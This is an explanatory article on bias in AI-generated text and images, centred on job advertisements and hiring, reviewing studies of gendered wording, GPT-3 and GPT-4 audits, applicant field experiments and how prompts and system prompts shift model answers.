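# Bias in AI-generated text and images beyond the training data, with job advertising and hiring as the main case

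## What does it mean for a generated text or picture to be biased?

Generative AI systems produce text, pictures and other material in response to a written request. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write job advertisements, application letters and assessments of candidates. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion draw people at work. The output is biased when it systematically portrays or treats some groups less favorably than others, or when it shows some groups more or less often than it should by some standard.

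Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems and found that 155 gave no working definition of bias. Friedman and Nissenbaum proposed an early definition in 1996, calling a computer system biased if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. "Systematically" matters for generated material because one advertisement that calls the future carpenter "he" proves little, but 95 out of 100 doing so would show a pattern.

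Bias can do harm in two ways. Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed or left out, such as when an image generator draws every carpenter as a man. Allocative harm occurs when a group gets fewer jobs, less pay or fewer opportunities, such as when a screening program ranks women's applications lower. A job advertisement can cause both, since a woman who thinks it describes somebody else may not apply.

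### One request, from training data to reader

Suppose an employer types "write a job ad for a carpenter" into a recruitment website. The language model behind the site first learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text, its training data. If sentences about carpenters in that text mostly continue with "he", the model will give "he" a high probability at the same point in a new sentence. Engineers call the result of this stage a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

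In post-training, people write example answers and rate the system's attempts, and further training shifts the model toward the answers the raters preferred. Raters who like punchy advertisements could reward words about toughness and competition without thinking about gender. The recruitment company then places its own instructions, called the system prompt, before whatever the employer types, and the employer usually never sees them. An instruction to write for "young, energetic tradespeople" would bias every advertisement on the site toward younger applicants.

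The next stage is the prompt, the employer's request to the model, where "craftsman" suggests a gender that "carpenter" leaves open. The model then computes a probability for each possible next word, and a step called sampling picks one. If "he" has a probability of 70 percent and "she" 30 percent, sampling in proportion to those probabilities puts "he" in about 70 of 100 advertisements. With the same model and training data, a setting that always picks the most likely word puts "he" in all 100. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) includes the sampling rules in its map of the AI life cycle, any stage of which can introduce bias.

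The employer submits the finished text to an advertising platform and chooses an audience, perhaps all adults within thirty kilometers. The platform's ad delivery system then selects which of them see the advertisement. If the system favors people who seem likely to click, and men have clicked on carpentry jobs more often, a neutrally worded advertisement may reach mostly men.

Finally, readers can add a bias that the output lacked, whether they are jobseekers or the recruiters and programs that later read the applications. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what ‘algorithmic bias’ is (… and what it is not)* (2021) gives an example from the courts, where Kentucky judges were more likely to override a tool's recommendation to grant bail when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white.

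### The same output against different targets

Suppose an image generator draws 100 workers in some occupation and 70 of them are men. Whether the pictures are biased depends on the target distribution, which is the group shares they are judged against. They show 20 men too many if the target is equal shares of men and women. If the target is the country's workforce in that occupation, they show the right number where men hold 70 percent of the jobs and 20 too few where men hold 90 percent.

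There are decent reasons for each choice. Someone illustrating an article about the present workforce wants pictures that resemble it, and equal shares would mislead the reader. A recruiter has less use for resemblance, because the present workforce may reflect earlier exclusion, and an advertisement that copies it helps to keep it that way. Measurement can't settle which choice is right. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "bias" is always relative to some standard, even when the standard is unstated. It notes that a law or a protected attribute can supply an external standard for decisions, but that most of what people ask of a language model has none. Hiring includes both kinds of case. An auditor can test the rejection of an application against a rule, but there is no comparable rule for a picture of a carpenter on a careers page.

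A third possible target is the training data itself. Comparing the output with the data doesn't show what would be fair, but it helps to locate a cause. Bias amplification is the output share minus the data share, counted for the group that the data already favor. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the measure for image recognition. Women filled the role of cook in 66 percent of the cooking pictures in the training set and in 84 percent of the trained model's predictions, an amplification of 18 points. For the output that is 70 percent male, amplification is plus 10 points if the training data were 60 percent male and minus 10 points if they were 80 percent male. In the second case the model reduces the imbalance in its data, but the male share of its output is still 20 points above half.

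The result of the subtraction depends heavily on which training pictures one counts. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's output with its training images for 62 occupations. Women made up 25 percent of the engineers in the training images and 10 percent in the generated ones, an apparent amplification of 15 points. However, many of the training captions mentioned gender, and the prompts did not. Among training images whose captions also left gender out, women were 10 percent of engineers, the same share as in the generated images. Across all occupations, the average amplification fell from 12.6 points to 4.4 once the comparison used only captions that resembled the prompts and contained no gender words, so most, but not all, of the apparent amplification came from differences between the captions and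 the prompts.

Auditors can also test the narrower question of whether a demographic signal changes the result. In a paired audit, they change only that signal and compare the outputs. They might submit the same application under a man's name and a woman's name, or request a reference letter for each name based on identical facts, and repeat this many times because sampling makes single outputs vary. A consistent difference must come from the name, or from something else the name suggests, such as age or class. Auditors cannot tell from this whether the system acquired that response from its training data or from a later step. Paired audits also do not suit cases like the carpenter advertisement, which has no candidate whose name could be changed. There, auditors have to count outputs and defend a target.

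### Why data can only seem balanced

A set of training pictures can have equal numbers of women and men overall but not within each occupation. Suppose a developer who wants even-handed output collects 1,000 pictures, 500 of women and 500 of men. Of these, 100 show nurses, 90 of them women, and the other 900 show 410 women and 490 men. The set would pass a check of the totals, but a generator trained on it would still learn what a nurse looks like from nine women for every man, and would draw on those examples when asked for a picture of a nurse.

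Balancing each occupation separately is better, but captions can undo the balance. Seshadri and colleagues found that 68 percent of the training captions for female mechanics stated the person's gender, against 30 percent for male mechanics; people tend to mention what they find unusual. In an imaginary set of 50 female and 50 male mechanics, those rates would leave 16 women and 35 men with captions that say only "mechanic". The closest matches for the prompt "mechanic" would then be 69 percent male, even though the set is balanced.

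The rest of a picture can also indicate a person's gender. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, covered each person in a collection of everyday photographs with a rectangle and trained a program to guess the person's gender from what remained. It scored 70.8 percent on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. A program given only the average amounts of red, green and blue in the whole image scored 58 percent, probably because many of the men stood on grassy sports fields. When Meister and colleagues repeated the covering experiments on gender-balanced data, they got similar results. A developer can equalize the number of men and women without changing the settings they appear in, their poses or their distance from the camera. The image-recognition study *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) had already reported that balanced data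 did not produce unbiased predictions.

### The dispute over whether bias is a data problem

A well-known argument on this question took place on Twitter in June 2020. PULSE, a research program that generates a sharp face from a blurred one, had produced a white man's face from a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said the program's face generator had learned mainly from pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then a leader of Google's work on ethical AI, replied that one cannot reduce harms to dataset bias.

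LeCun's argument in the posts that The Gradient collected is stronger than the slogan. In older systems, engineers chose by hand which image features the program would use, and their choices could favor one group. A modern network learns its features from raw pixels, and the choice of one general type of network over another does not by itself make a system favor one group, so the data are probably the main source of bias. LeCun also listed features, architecture, the training objective, and deployment as sources. As a remedy, he proposed making each category appear equally often during training.

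Five years later, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provided the best quantitative test of this view. The researchers labeled the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in a public collection of captioned web images. For thousands of words such as "sailor" or "client", they compared the share of women in the matching images with the gender leaning of models trained on this or similar data. A linear fit to the share of women accounted for roughly 60 to 70 percent of the variation in gender bias between words, both in early versions of Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions.

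That is a lot for such a crude predictor, but it does not mean that the data cause 60 to 70 percent of the bias. Suppose women make up 40, 50 and 60 percent of the training pictures for three occupations, and 20, 50 and 80 percent of the generated ones. A straight line fits these points perfectly, but the model has tripled the distance from equal shares. The unexplained part is just as hard to attribute, because Girrbach and colleagues suggest that it could come from indirect associations in the data or from amplification by the model. Their results for race were inconclusive.

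Gebru objected to more than the accuracy of a causal claim. In a workshop talk that Last Week in AI quoted, she said that fairness is "about society as well", beyond data sets and mathematics. On this view, bias can also come from who builds a system, whom they test it on and how others use it. If the platform shows the carpenter advertisement mainly to men, for example, correcting the language model's training text will not bring it to women. Others in the exchange made technical arguments. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that even a system trained on data from the whole American population would make almost everyone look white under one common measure of error, but might not under another.

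Hooker (2021) developed such objections at length in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*. To repair the data, a developer must know in advance which attributes will cause trouble and have complete labels for those attributes and every proxy for them. This is rarely possible with web-scale text and images, so some imbalance stays in the data, and design choices affect how much harm it does. Hooker cites experiments in which compressing a model disproportionately worsened its performance on rare groups, and others in which privacy techniques reduced accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. The length of training also matters, because networks learn rare features late and miss them if training stops early.

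LeCun's side can fairly reply that in Hooker's examples the design choice hurts a group largely because the group is rare in the data, so equal frequencies would remove much of the effect. Her examples also concern errors in recognition and classification, so they do not show how large such effects are in a generated advertisement. But Hooker does not ask developers to ignore the data. She argues that a developer who cannot fully repair it can still choose a less harmful design. The two sides agree more about causes than their quarrel suggests, and differ mostly about where the effort should go.

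Researchers still disagree, as they did about earlier systems, on how much bias comes from training data. *Counting Worlds Branching Time Semantics for post-hoc Bias Mitigation in generative AI* (2026) attributes bias primarily to unbalanced training data, which other components then amplify. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) rejects the idea that bias arises from training data alone and names seven sources: training data, the goals set for the model, its architecture and way of splitting text into units, system prompts and guardrails, later training, users' prompts, and the design of evaluations. Evaluations can introduce bias because a developer who adjusts a model until it produces equal numbers of men and women on a test builds the tester's target distribution into the product.

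Johnson's list doesn't say how much each of the seven routes contributes to bias, and the finished advertisement alone isn't enough to work this out, because later routes act on the results of earlier ones. Estimating one route's contribution requires an experiment that changes a single step and holds the others fixed. Such an experiment could compare one base model before and after post-training, one model under two prompts, or one advertisement under two delivery settings.

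## Are job advertisements written by AI biased?

By 1973, American newspapers had stopped sorting job advertisements into separate columns for men and women. Few employers now write that they want a man, but they can still hint at it through their choice of words. Most audits of AI-written advertisements look for such hints using a method from psychology that predates these AI systems.

Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011), in *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, compiled two lists of about 40 entries each. The masculine list contains mostly agentic words, which relate to competition and dominance, such as "ambitious", "decisive" and "leader". The feminine list contains mostly communal words, which relate to cooperation and support, such as "understanding", "loyal" and "interpersonal". The researchers took the entries from published lists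 of agentic and communal words and of traits that people link with men or women. Many entries are word stems, so "compet-" matches "competitive", "competition" and "competitor".

An advertisement gets two scores, which are the percentages of its words that match each list. Here is an invented example of 40 words:

> Leading joinery firm seeks a confident carpenter. You will analyze drawings, fit doors and stairs, and support two apprentices. Responsibilities include keeping the van tidy. We offer competitive pay, a pension and thirty days of holiday. Apply by next Friday.

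"Leading", "confident", "analyze" and "competitive" match the masculine list, so the masculine score is 4 out of 40 words, or 10 percent. "Support" and "responsibilities" match the feminine list, which gives 5 percent. By this method the advertisement leans masculine, but some of the matches are misleading. "Competitive pay" means decent wages, and "responsibilities" counts as feminine only because it starts like "responsive". If the employer writes "local joinery firm", "read drawings" and "good pay" instead, the masculine score drops to 2.5 percent even though the job is the same.

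### What the 2011 experiments showed

Gaucher and colleagues first measured the share of masculine and feminine words in 493 advertisements from two Canadian job sites. Masculine words made up 0.97 percent of the text for male-dominated occupations, such as plumber and engineer, and 0.70 percent for female-dominated ones, such as nurse and bookkeeper. Feminine words were about equally common in both. A second sample, of 3,640 postings for student work placements, showed the same pattern, with masculine words at 1.12 percent and 0.91 percent respectively. Both gaps are small, and the first amounts to less than one extra masculine word in a 300-word advertisement.

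The experiments used much more strongly gendered wording. The researchers wrote a masculine and a feminine version of each of six advertisements, describing similar duties in different words. The masculine version of one advertisement described an engineering firm as "determined to stand apart from the competition", while the feminine version described it as "committed to understanding the engineering sector intimately". In a group of 96 students at a Canadian university, women rated the appeal of the masculine versions at an average of 4.16 on a seven-point scale and the feminine versions at 4.50. Men rated the masculine versions higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

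In another experiment, 118 women each read one version of an advertisement for a real estate agent. Their average rating of its appeal was 3.86 for the masculine version and 4.34 for the feminine one. The wording affected whether they expected to fit in, which seemed to account for part of the difference in appeal. It did not affect whether they thought they could do the job. No participant in any of the experiments mentioned the wording when the researchers asked what had influenced them.

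In these test advertisements, 7 to 8 percent of the words came from the lists, compared with about 1 percent in real ones. Gaucher and colleagues argue that job seekers who read dozens of mildly worded advertisements eventually see a comparable amount of this wording, but they did not test this. Their ratings also came from students, none of whom applied for anything. The experiments are good evidence that heavy agentic wording can put some women off, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary advertisement does, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

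### GPT-3 against human writers

In *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements*, Borchers, Gala and colleagues (2022) ran what was, to their knowledge, the first study of bias in generated job advertisements. They used a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model before ChatGPT, that the company had already adapted to follow requests. The title refers to one of the advertisements the model wrote, which began "Handsome carpenter with an eye for detail needed".

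To choose occupations, the researchers asked GPT-3 for the gender of a typical worker 1,000 times per job. They took the five jobs with the most male answers (plumber, engineer, carpenter, electrician and software developer), the five with the most female answers (nurse, housekeeper, occupational therapist, secretary and social worker), and five near the middle (artist, tester, administrator, project manager and writer). Almost every gendered answer was male for carpenters and female for nurses.

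The researchers used nine neutral prompts, such as "Write a job ad for a carpenter", and generated 40 advertisements per prompt for each of the 15 occupations, 5,400 in all. For comparison, they collected 1,275 real advertisements for the same occupations from a British job site.

They wanted a broader measure than the 2011 lists. They began with six word counts, which also covered superlatives, verbs of power and agency, and words that people rate as pleasant, exciting or dominant. A statistical technique for finding measures that rise and fall together, principal component analysis, showed that several of the male-associated counts moved as a group. The final score averages four of them:

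bias score = (masculine words + gender-laden words + superlatives + strongly pleasant, exciting or dominant words) ÷ (4 × all words)

The formula excludes feminine words because the researchers found the results for them hard to interpret. The score therefore measures how much male-associated language an advertisement contains, and a writer cannot lower it by replacing a neutral word with a communal one.

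The team also tested whether the generated advertisements were realistic, since an unbiased advertisement is no use if it doesn't make sense. They trained a program to tell real advertisements from generated ones. The real ones were more than five times as long, so the team cut every text to 500 characters to prevent the program from using length to tell them apart. Three people also judged a small sample from each set.

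| Source of the advertisements | Number | Bias score compared with GPT-3 on neutral prompts | Share of sample that people took for human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, neutral prompts | 5,400 | baseline | 0% |
| Real advertisements | 1,275 | −15.4% | 100% |
| GPT-3, diversity prompts | 5,397 | −1.3% (not significant) | 3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on all real advertisements | 600 | −17.1% | 95% |
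| GPT-3 fine-tuned on low-bias advertisements | 600 | −41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on high-bias advertisements | 596 | +9.0% | 90% |

GPT-3's advertisements scored about 18 percent higher on this measure of bias than the human-written ones.

The nine diversity prompts made no significant difference overall, although they slightly lowered the score for jobs dominated by men. The five prompts that asked for an unbiased or gender-neutral advertisement or described the employer as fair all scored a little above the neutral average of 0.059, while the three that mentioned diversity or minority hiring all scored below it. The best, "We are focused on hiring minority groups", scored 0.046. Perhaps a request for neutrality gives the model nothing concrete to write about. In one case GPT-3 just added the sentence "This is a gender neutral job ad."

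Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples, had a far larger effect. The team fine-tuned one version of GPT-3 on the tenth of the real advertisements with the lowest bias scores for each job, 127 in total, and another on the 125 with the highest. Both versions started from the same model, with the same original training data, so the gap between −41.8 and +9.0 percent must come almost entirely from the roughly 125 advertisements used to fine-tune each one.

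Selecting low-bias examples accounts for about 25 points of the 41.8 percent reduction. Fine-tuning on all the real advertisements lowered the score by 17.1 percent on its own, roughly to the human level. The fine-tuned models also wrote much longer advertisements, averaging 260 words instead of 82. They included salaries and specific duties, and this plain detail probably dilutes the loaded words.

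Even those 25 points should be interpreted cautiously, because the researchers picked the training examples with the same score they later used to judge the output. A model that has just learned from text with few of the listed words will produce few of them. Borchers and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests with independent measures.

### What a word count misses

Suppose the joinery firm adds the sentence "He will report to the site manager" to its advertisement. None of those seven words is on the 2011 lists, so the sentence only makes the text longer, and the masculine score falls from 10 percent to 8.5 percent. The score improves even though this is the most openly gendered sentence in the advertisement, because the lists leave out words such as "he" and "handsome".

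A gender score also misses other kinds of discrimination. One of the fine-tuned models wrote an advertisement for an engineer "Willing to work as a Christian without compromising your values". Borchers and colleagues say that they had no comparable measure for religion, race, age or disability. Employers who check only for gendered words could therefore publish an advertisement with much more serious problems than the word "competitive".

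The composite score can also overstate bias. Because it counts strongly pleasant and exciting words, an enthusiastic advertisement for a nurse will score as more biased than a dull one. GPT-3's advertisements were short and thin on detail, and they may have scored higher than the human ones partly because of sales language rather than bias.

Borchers and colleagues suggest that the mix of people who apply would be a more accurate measure of bias than any of these, but they had no applicants to observe.

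### Audits of later models

In 2022 the same researchers thought employers were unlikely to use GPT-3 widely for this purpose in the near future, but ChatGPT came out that November. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) used patterns of wording to estimate how much of the text in LinkedIn job postings language models had written or modified. By October 2023 the share was about 3 percent across organizations of all sizes, and 7 to 15 percent, depending on the type of job, for those with ten or fewer employees. These estimates are three years old and almost certainly too low for today.

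*Uncovering Gender Bias in AI-Generated Job Ads*, a student poster by Yanni from the University of Vienna, applied the 2011 lists of gender-coded words to 836 advertisements written by GPT-4, a successor to GPT-3. Of these, 78.5 percent were male-coded and 7.9 percent female-coded. Among 839 advertisements written by humans, 15.1 percent were male-coded and 15.5 percent female-coded, and most of the rest were neutral.

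That is a huge difference, but I would not lean on it.

 

The poster describes leaving out the heading "Responsibilities", which is feminine according to the word lists, only for the GPT-4 set. If the human-written advertisements kept it, the comparison was biased toward finding more masculine wording in the AI-written ones. The poster also doesn't report matching the two sets by occupation. GPT-4's frequent masculine terms included "analytical" and "decisions", which may reflect more office jobs in its set.

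Develop Diverse, a company that sells inclusive-writing software, also compared human and AI advertisements. It ran 1,439 of them through its own scoring system and reported that GPT-4's were 29.3 percent "more biased" than human ones. The figure compares average inclusivity scores of 57.8 out of 100 for human writers and 40.9 for GPT-4, even though the company's linguist had asked the model for inclusive advertisements. An earlier study by the company had put the gap at 40 percent. The gap narrowed mostly because the human average fell from 65 to 58, while the AI average rose by only about 2 points. The company has an interest in the result, since it recommends its own product as part of the remedy.

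Both comparisons depend heavily on the choice of human-written advertisements. Yanni's were evenly balanced between masculine and feminine wording, whereas both samples that Gaucher and colleagues collected contained more masculine words than feminine ones.

Employers now have much newer models than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Independent audits of advertisements written by the models of 2025 and 2026 are very hard to find, so it is not known whether these models use more or less agentic wording than GPT-3 did. Recent research has mostly turned to related questions. For example, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examines how a job posting's language changes the way models treat candidates.

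*Foundation Models at Work* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned to rewrite existing job descriptions more inclusively. In simulated hiring, the selection ratio for women fell from 0.84 to 0.83, and the ratio for men rose from 0.76 to 0.81. Both changes are small compared with the variation between advertisements. The model also changed facts in a few rewrites, replacing "Princeton" with "Paris" and "NVIDIA" with "MIT", and such errors would probably matter more to applicants than an occasional masculine adjective.

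### Does the wording change who applies?

Real job seekers seem to react less to gendered wording than the students in the 2011 research did. Castilla and Rho (2023), in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, found negligible effects in two studies. According to MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women*, the first study covered 296,000 American job postings and 487,000 job seekers. When the wording was one standard deviation more feminine, the probability that a woman, compared with a man, would inquire about the job was only 0.3 percent higher.

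That study was observational, so differences between the jobs could have hidden an effect. The second study was an experiment in which about 1,500 people who had shown interest in a part-time research assistant job saw a feminine, masculine or neutral description of it. The wording had no statistically significant effect on whether women applied. With roughly 500 people per version and only one job, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it should have detected a large one.

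Two larger experiments changed the grammatical gender of job advertisements rather than their agentic or communal tone. In Spanish, a job title such as "ingeniero" (engineer) is masculine, and employers traditionally use that form for everyone. In *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) worked with a Latin American technology job board, whose staff rewrote a random half of 2,535 advertisements in gender-neutral language. Across the whole sample, the rewriting did not change the share of women among applicants.

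The effect depended on how common gender-neutral wording was in similar advertisements posted at the same time. When only about a fifth of them used it, neutral wording raised women's share of applicants by 3.7 percentage points, from a base of 14.6 percent. Del Carpio and Fujiwara found no clear effect when neutral wording was common. They conclude that women take neutral wording, when it is unusual, as a sign of what the employer is like. In a second experiment, women in the sector rated firms with gender-neutral advertisements as more likely to have an inclusive culture and to employ more women, especially if they had just seen an advertisement in the masculine form.

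*The Gender of Opportunity* (Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle, 2026) tested an even smaller change in a study of 1,898 advertisements on a German platform, randomly replacing masculine titles such as "Entwickler" (developer) with the inclusive form "Entwickler:in". Applications from women rose by about 50 percent in business and management, with no fall in applications from men. The change had no such effect in marketing and sales or in information technology as a whole, and none on average across the three fields. Gorny and colleagues suggest that a title affects whether women apply only where they are unsure what to expect from an employer. That fits the results, but the researchers had not predicted which field would show an effect, so the 50 percent increase needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

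If inclusive wording works as a signal, AI could weaken it. When an employer takes the trouble to write "Entwickler:in", readers learn something about the firm, but once a writing tool puts that form into every advertisement, they learn only that the employer used the tool. This follows from the Spanish-language result, though nobody has tested it directly.

Some gendered words also describe real working conditions. *Gendered language in job ads and applicant behavior* (2025), a study of Indian advertisements, found that words linked with men and with less flexibility, such as those about frequent travel or unusual hours, were associated with higher pay and a smaller share of women among applicants. Deleting such words would hide these conditions from applicants without changing the job. The opposite error, adding a condition the job does not have, may matter more for AI. A model that expands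 a short request by inventing a plausible requirement for weekend work could discourage applicants whom the real job would have suited. Checking the advertisement against a list of agentic words would not catch this error.

### What happened when employers used AI drafts

*More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) provides the best evidence on AI-written advertisements in an actual labor market. In June and July 2023, a large online marketplace for freelance work offered some new employers, chosen at random, a first draft written by a language model. The employer described the job in a sentence or two, received a full post and could edit it before publishing. The experiment included 181,962 employers, and three quarters of those offered a draft accepted.

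Employers with access to the tool were 20 percent more likely to publish a job and spent about 40 percent less time writing it. Their posts attracted 5 percent more applications, yet these employers were 18 percent less likely to hire anyone. Wiles and Horton found two reasons: the tool drew in employers who were less serious about hiring, and it led others to put less effort into saying exactly what they needed. The AI-assisted posts were also more alike than the rest. An updated account, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), estimates that the time job seekers lost was worth six times the time employers saved.

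The main outcomes were whether employers posted a job, how many people applied and whether anyone was hired. They did not include the applicants' gender, race or age, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra applications came equally from all groups. Gorny and colleagues cite earlier research that gives some reason to suspect they did not. In that research, women applied more narrowly than similar men, especially when an opportunity was ambiguous. A vague AI draft might therefore deter more women than men even if its masculine and feminine words were balanced.

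No published field experiment appears to have tested whether AI-written job advertisements change who applies. Such an experiment would not be hard to run, since the Latin American job board could already infer nearly every applicant's gender from a first name. Researchers would need to randomly assign AI and human drafts to the same vacancies and count who applied. They would also need to record who saw each advertisement, to separate the effect of the wording from that of ad delivery.

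## How much does the wording of a prompt change the result?

The same model can treat a group differently depending on what people write in front of it. Information about a group can enter a request in four ways:

- The user names the group. A jobseeker writes, "I am a woman applying for an engineering job. What salary should I ask for?"
- The user's words imply a group. Another jobseeker writes, "Maybe we could draft a cover letter together?", in a style that linguists find more often among women.
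- The user leaves the group open. An employer types "Write a job ad for a carpenter", and any "he" or "she" comes from the model.
- A hidden instruction supplies the group. A careers website stores the note "The user is a 58-year-old man" and places it before every question he asks.

### Names, labels and ways of writing

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found that a name, a label and a dialect don't change a model's answers in the same way, even when they all suggest the same group. The researchers sent 14.8 million requests for salary, health and legal advice to three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They signaled the user's race through a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation with someone from the group, or African American English. The salary questions gave the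 job, city, education and experience, so race should have made no difference.

The team measured how far each cue shifted the model's answers from those it gave without a cue. The shifts for Black and White versions of the same cue were almost identical, with an average correlation of about 0.98. The shifts for different cues for the same group had a correlation of only about 0.66, and African American English had the least in common with the other cues.

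A high correlation does not rule out discrimination. If every Black user got a salary figure $1,000 below the matching White user's, the correlation would still be 1, so Tonneau and colleagues also compared the average answers. Labels and dialect often produced a gap between Black and White users, while names and earlier conversations produced little or none. The direction of the gap in GPT-5.2's legal advice depended on the cue. An audit that changes only names could therefore pass a model that treats dialect speakers differently. Kearney, Binns and Gal had already reported in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) that signs of race, gender and age in users' writing influenced answers in five fields, including job salaries.

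Small habits of phrasing can change the text a model produces. For *It's How You Ask* (2026), Van Koevering and Field took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), warm adjectives and "we", which earlier studies had found more often in women's language. The other was direct and used "I". Across four models from 2023 and 2024, the first style generally led to plainer and less formal text, most clearly in emails and job applications. Adding "Sign off as" and a man's or woman's name had virtually no effect.

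It is less clear that the hedged requests got worse service. In one example, a user proposed composing an email "together", and the reply offered help before giving the draft, while the reply to the direct request contained only the email. The model may have taken "together" literally, and friendly remarks around a draft can lower a formality score without changing the draft itself. Plain language may also suit a job application.

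In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, keeping work history, education and skills identical. The male versions had a man's name, "Mr.", "he/him" and agentic descriptions such as "decisive". The female versions had the female equivalents and communal descriptions such as "empathetic". Five models estimated salaries that were, on average, 1 to 2.8 percent higher for the male versions.

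The team then varied the descriptions and the gender markers separately on 300 résumés, using four models, each in two recruiter roles. Agentic descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in four of them, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Deleting the name from such a résumé would leave much of the gap.

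### When a hidden instruction names the group

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when information about the user comes from the system prompt instead of the user. They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all released in 2024. The information placed the user in one of 50 groups, which covered ethnicity, politics, religion, union membership, health, and sex, gender and sexuality. In one condition, the system prompt told the model that the user was, for example, a Christian. In another, the user wrote "I am" followed by the same group. Two others only hinted at the group through habits and values, and a control condition gave no information about the user.

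In the first task, the model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each kind of user. A separate program scored how negative each description was, from 0 to 1. For each group, the researchers subtracted the lowest score from the highest. For example, if a model's descriptions of union leaders scored between 0.1 for one kind of user and 0.6 for another, the range would be 0.5. The researchers averaged these ranges over all 50 groups and compared the averages for the two positions.

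| Company | Smaller model: system range minus user range | Larger model: system range minus user range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Google | 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) | 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| OpenAI | −0.003 (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.127 (GPT-4o) |

In five of the six models, descriptions depended more on the audience when the system prompt named it than when the user did, and the difference was greater in the larger model of each pair. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as propping up inequality and worker exploitation. When the user said they were a socialist, it described centrists as mostly middle-class professionals who value pragmatism.

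The wording changed along with the position, though. The system prompt told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's statement did not. That extra sentence could explain some of the difference, perhaps most of it. The result still matters because companies do write such instructions, but a test of position alone would need identical wording in both places.

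In the second task, which covered decisions, the model ranked four cases in each of 40 scenarios, including loans, organ transplants and job applications. In the job scenario, one applicant had exactly matching experience, another had stronger skills, the third had more education, and the fourth could start immediately. The prompt stated a group only for the person asking for the ranking, so changing that group should not have changed the order.

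Neumann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which for four cases without ties is

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ 6

In the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user said they were Black, and A, C, B, D when that information was in the system prompt. One of the six pairs switched order, which gives a tau of 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. With the information in the system prompt, the model also wrote its answer in an imitation of African American English.

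In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rankings deviated more from the control condition when the system prompt named the user's group than when the user's message did. The two deviations were similar in size, however, and the larger models showed the reverse pattern when the group was hinted at rather than named. The ranked cases had no group, so these results show that irrelevant information about the user can change a decision, but not that any group of applicants was disadvantaged.

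A user has almost no way to notice any of this. The model's developer writes one set of instructions, and the company that runs the website can add another. The company may not see the developer's instructions, and the user may not see either set. Asking the model is unreliable because some providers instruct their models not to reveal the system prompt. The jobseeker with the "58-year-old man" note sees only his own answer. To detect a difference, he would have to ask the same question without the note, which he can't do because he doesn't know it exists.

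### Does the wording of a job posting change a model's recommendations?

The text a model is given to read can affect its output, as can its instructions. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi, researchers at the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, varied the wording of job postings and the candidate's demographic group together. They tested six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Leading commercial systems are far more capable and may respond differently.

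For gender, the researchers used 20 agentic and 20 communal postings, based on the 2011 word lists. In the recruiter role, each model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend the job to a candidate. The prompt stated only the candidate's gender and that he or she was looking for work.

Women averaged 6.72 for agentic postings and 7.53 for communal ones. The effect size was 0.309, meaning that in random pairs of one agentic and one communal score, the communal score was higher about 31 percentage points more often than the agentic one. Men averaged 6.85 for agentic postings and 7.11 for communal ones, with an effect size of 0.118 that was not statistically significant. Adjusting for some models giving higher scores in general raised the effect size for women to 0.448.

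Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for women under agentic language, but their averages better fit an advantage for women under communal language. Women scored 0.13 points below men for agentic postings and 0.42 points above them for communal ones. The experiment had no neutral postings, so it cannot show whether agentic wording lowered women's scores or communal wording raised them.

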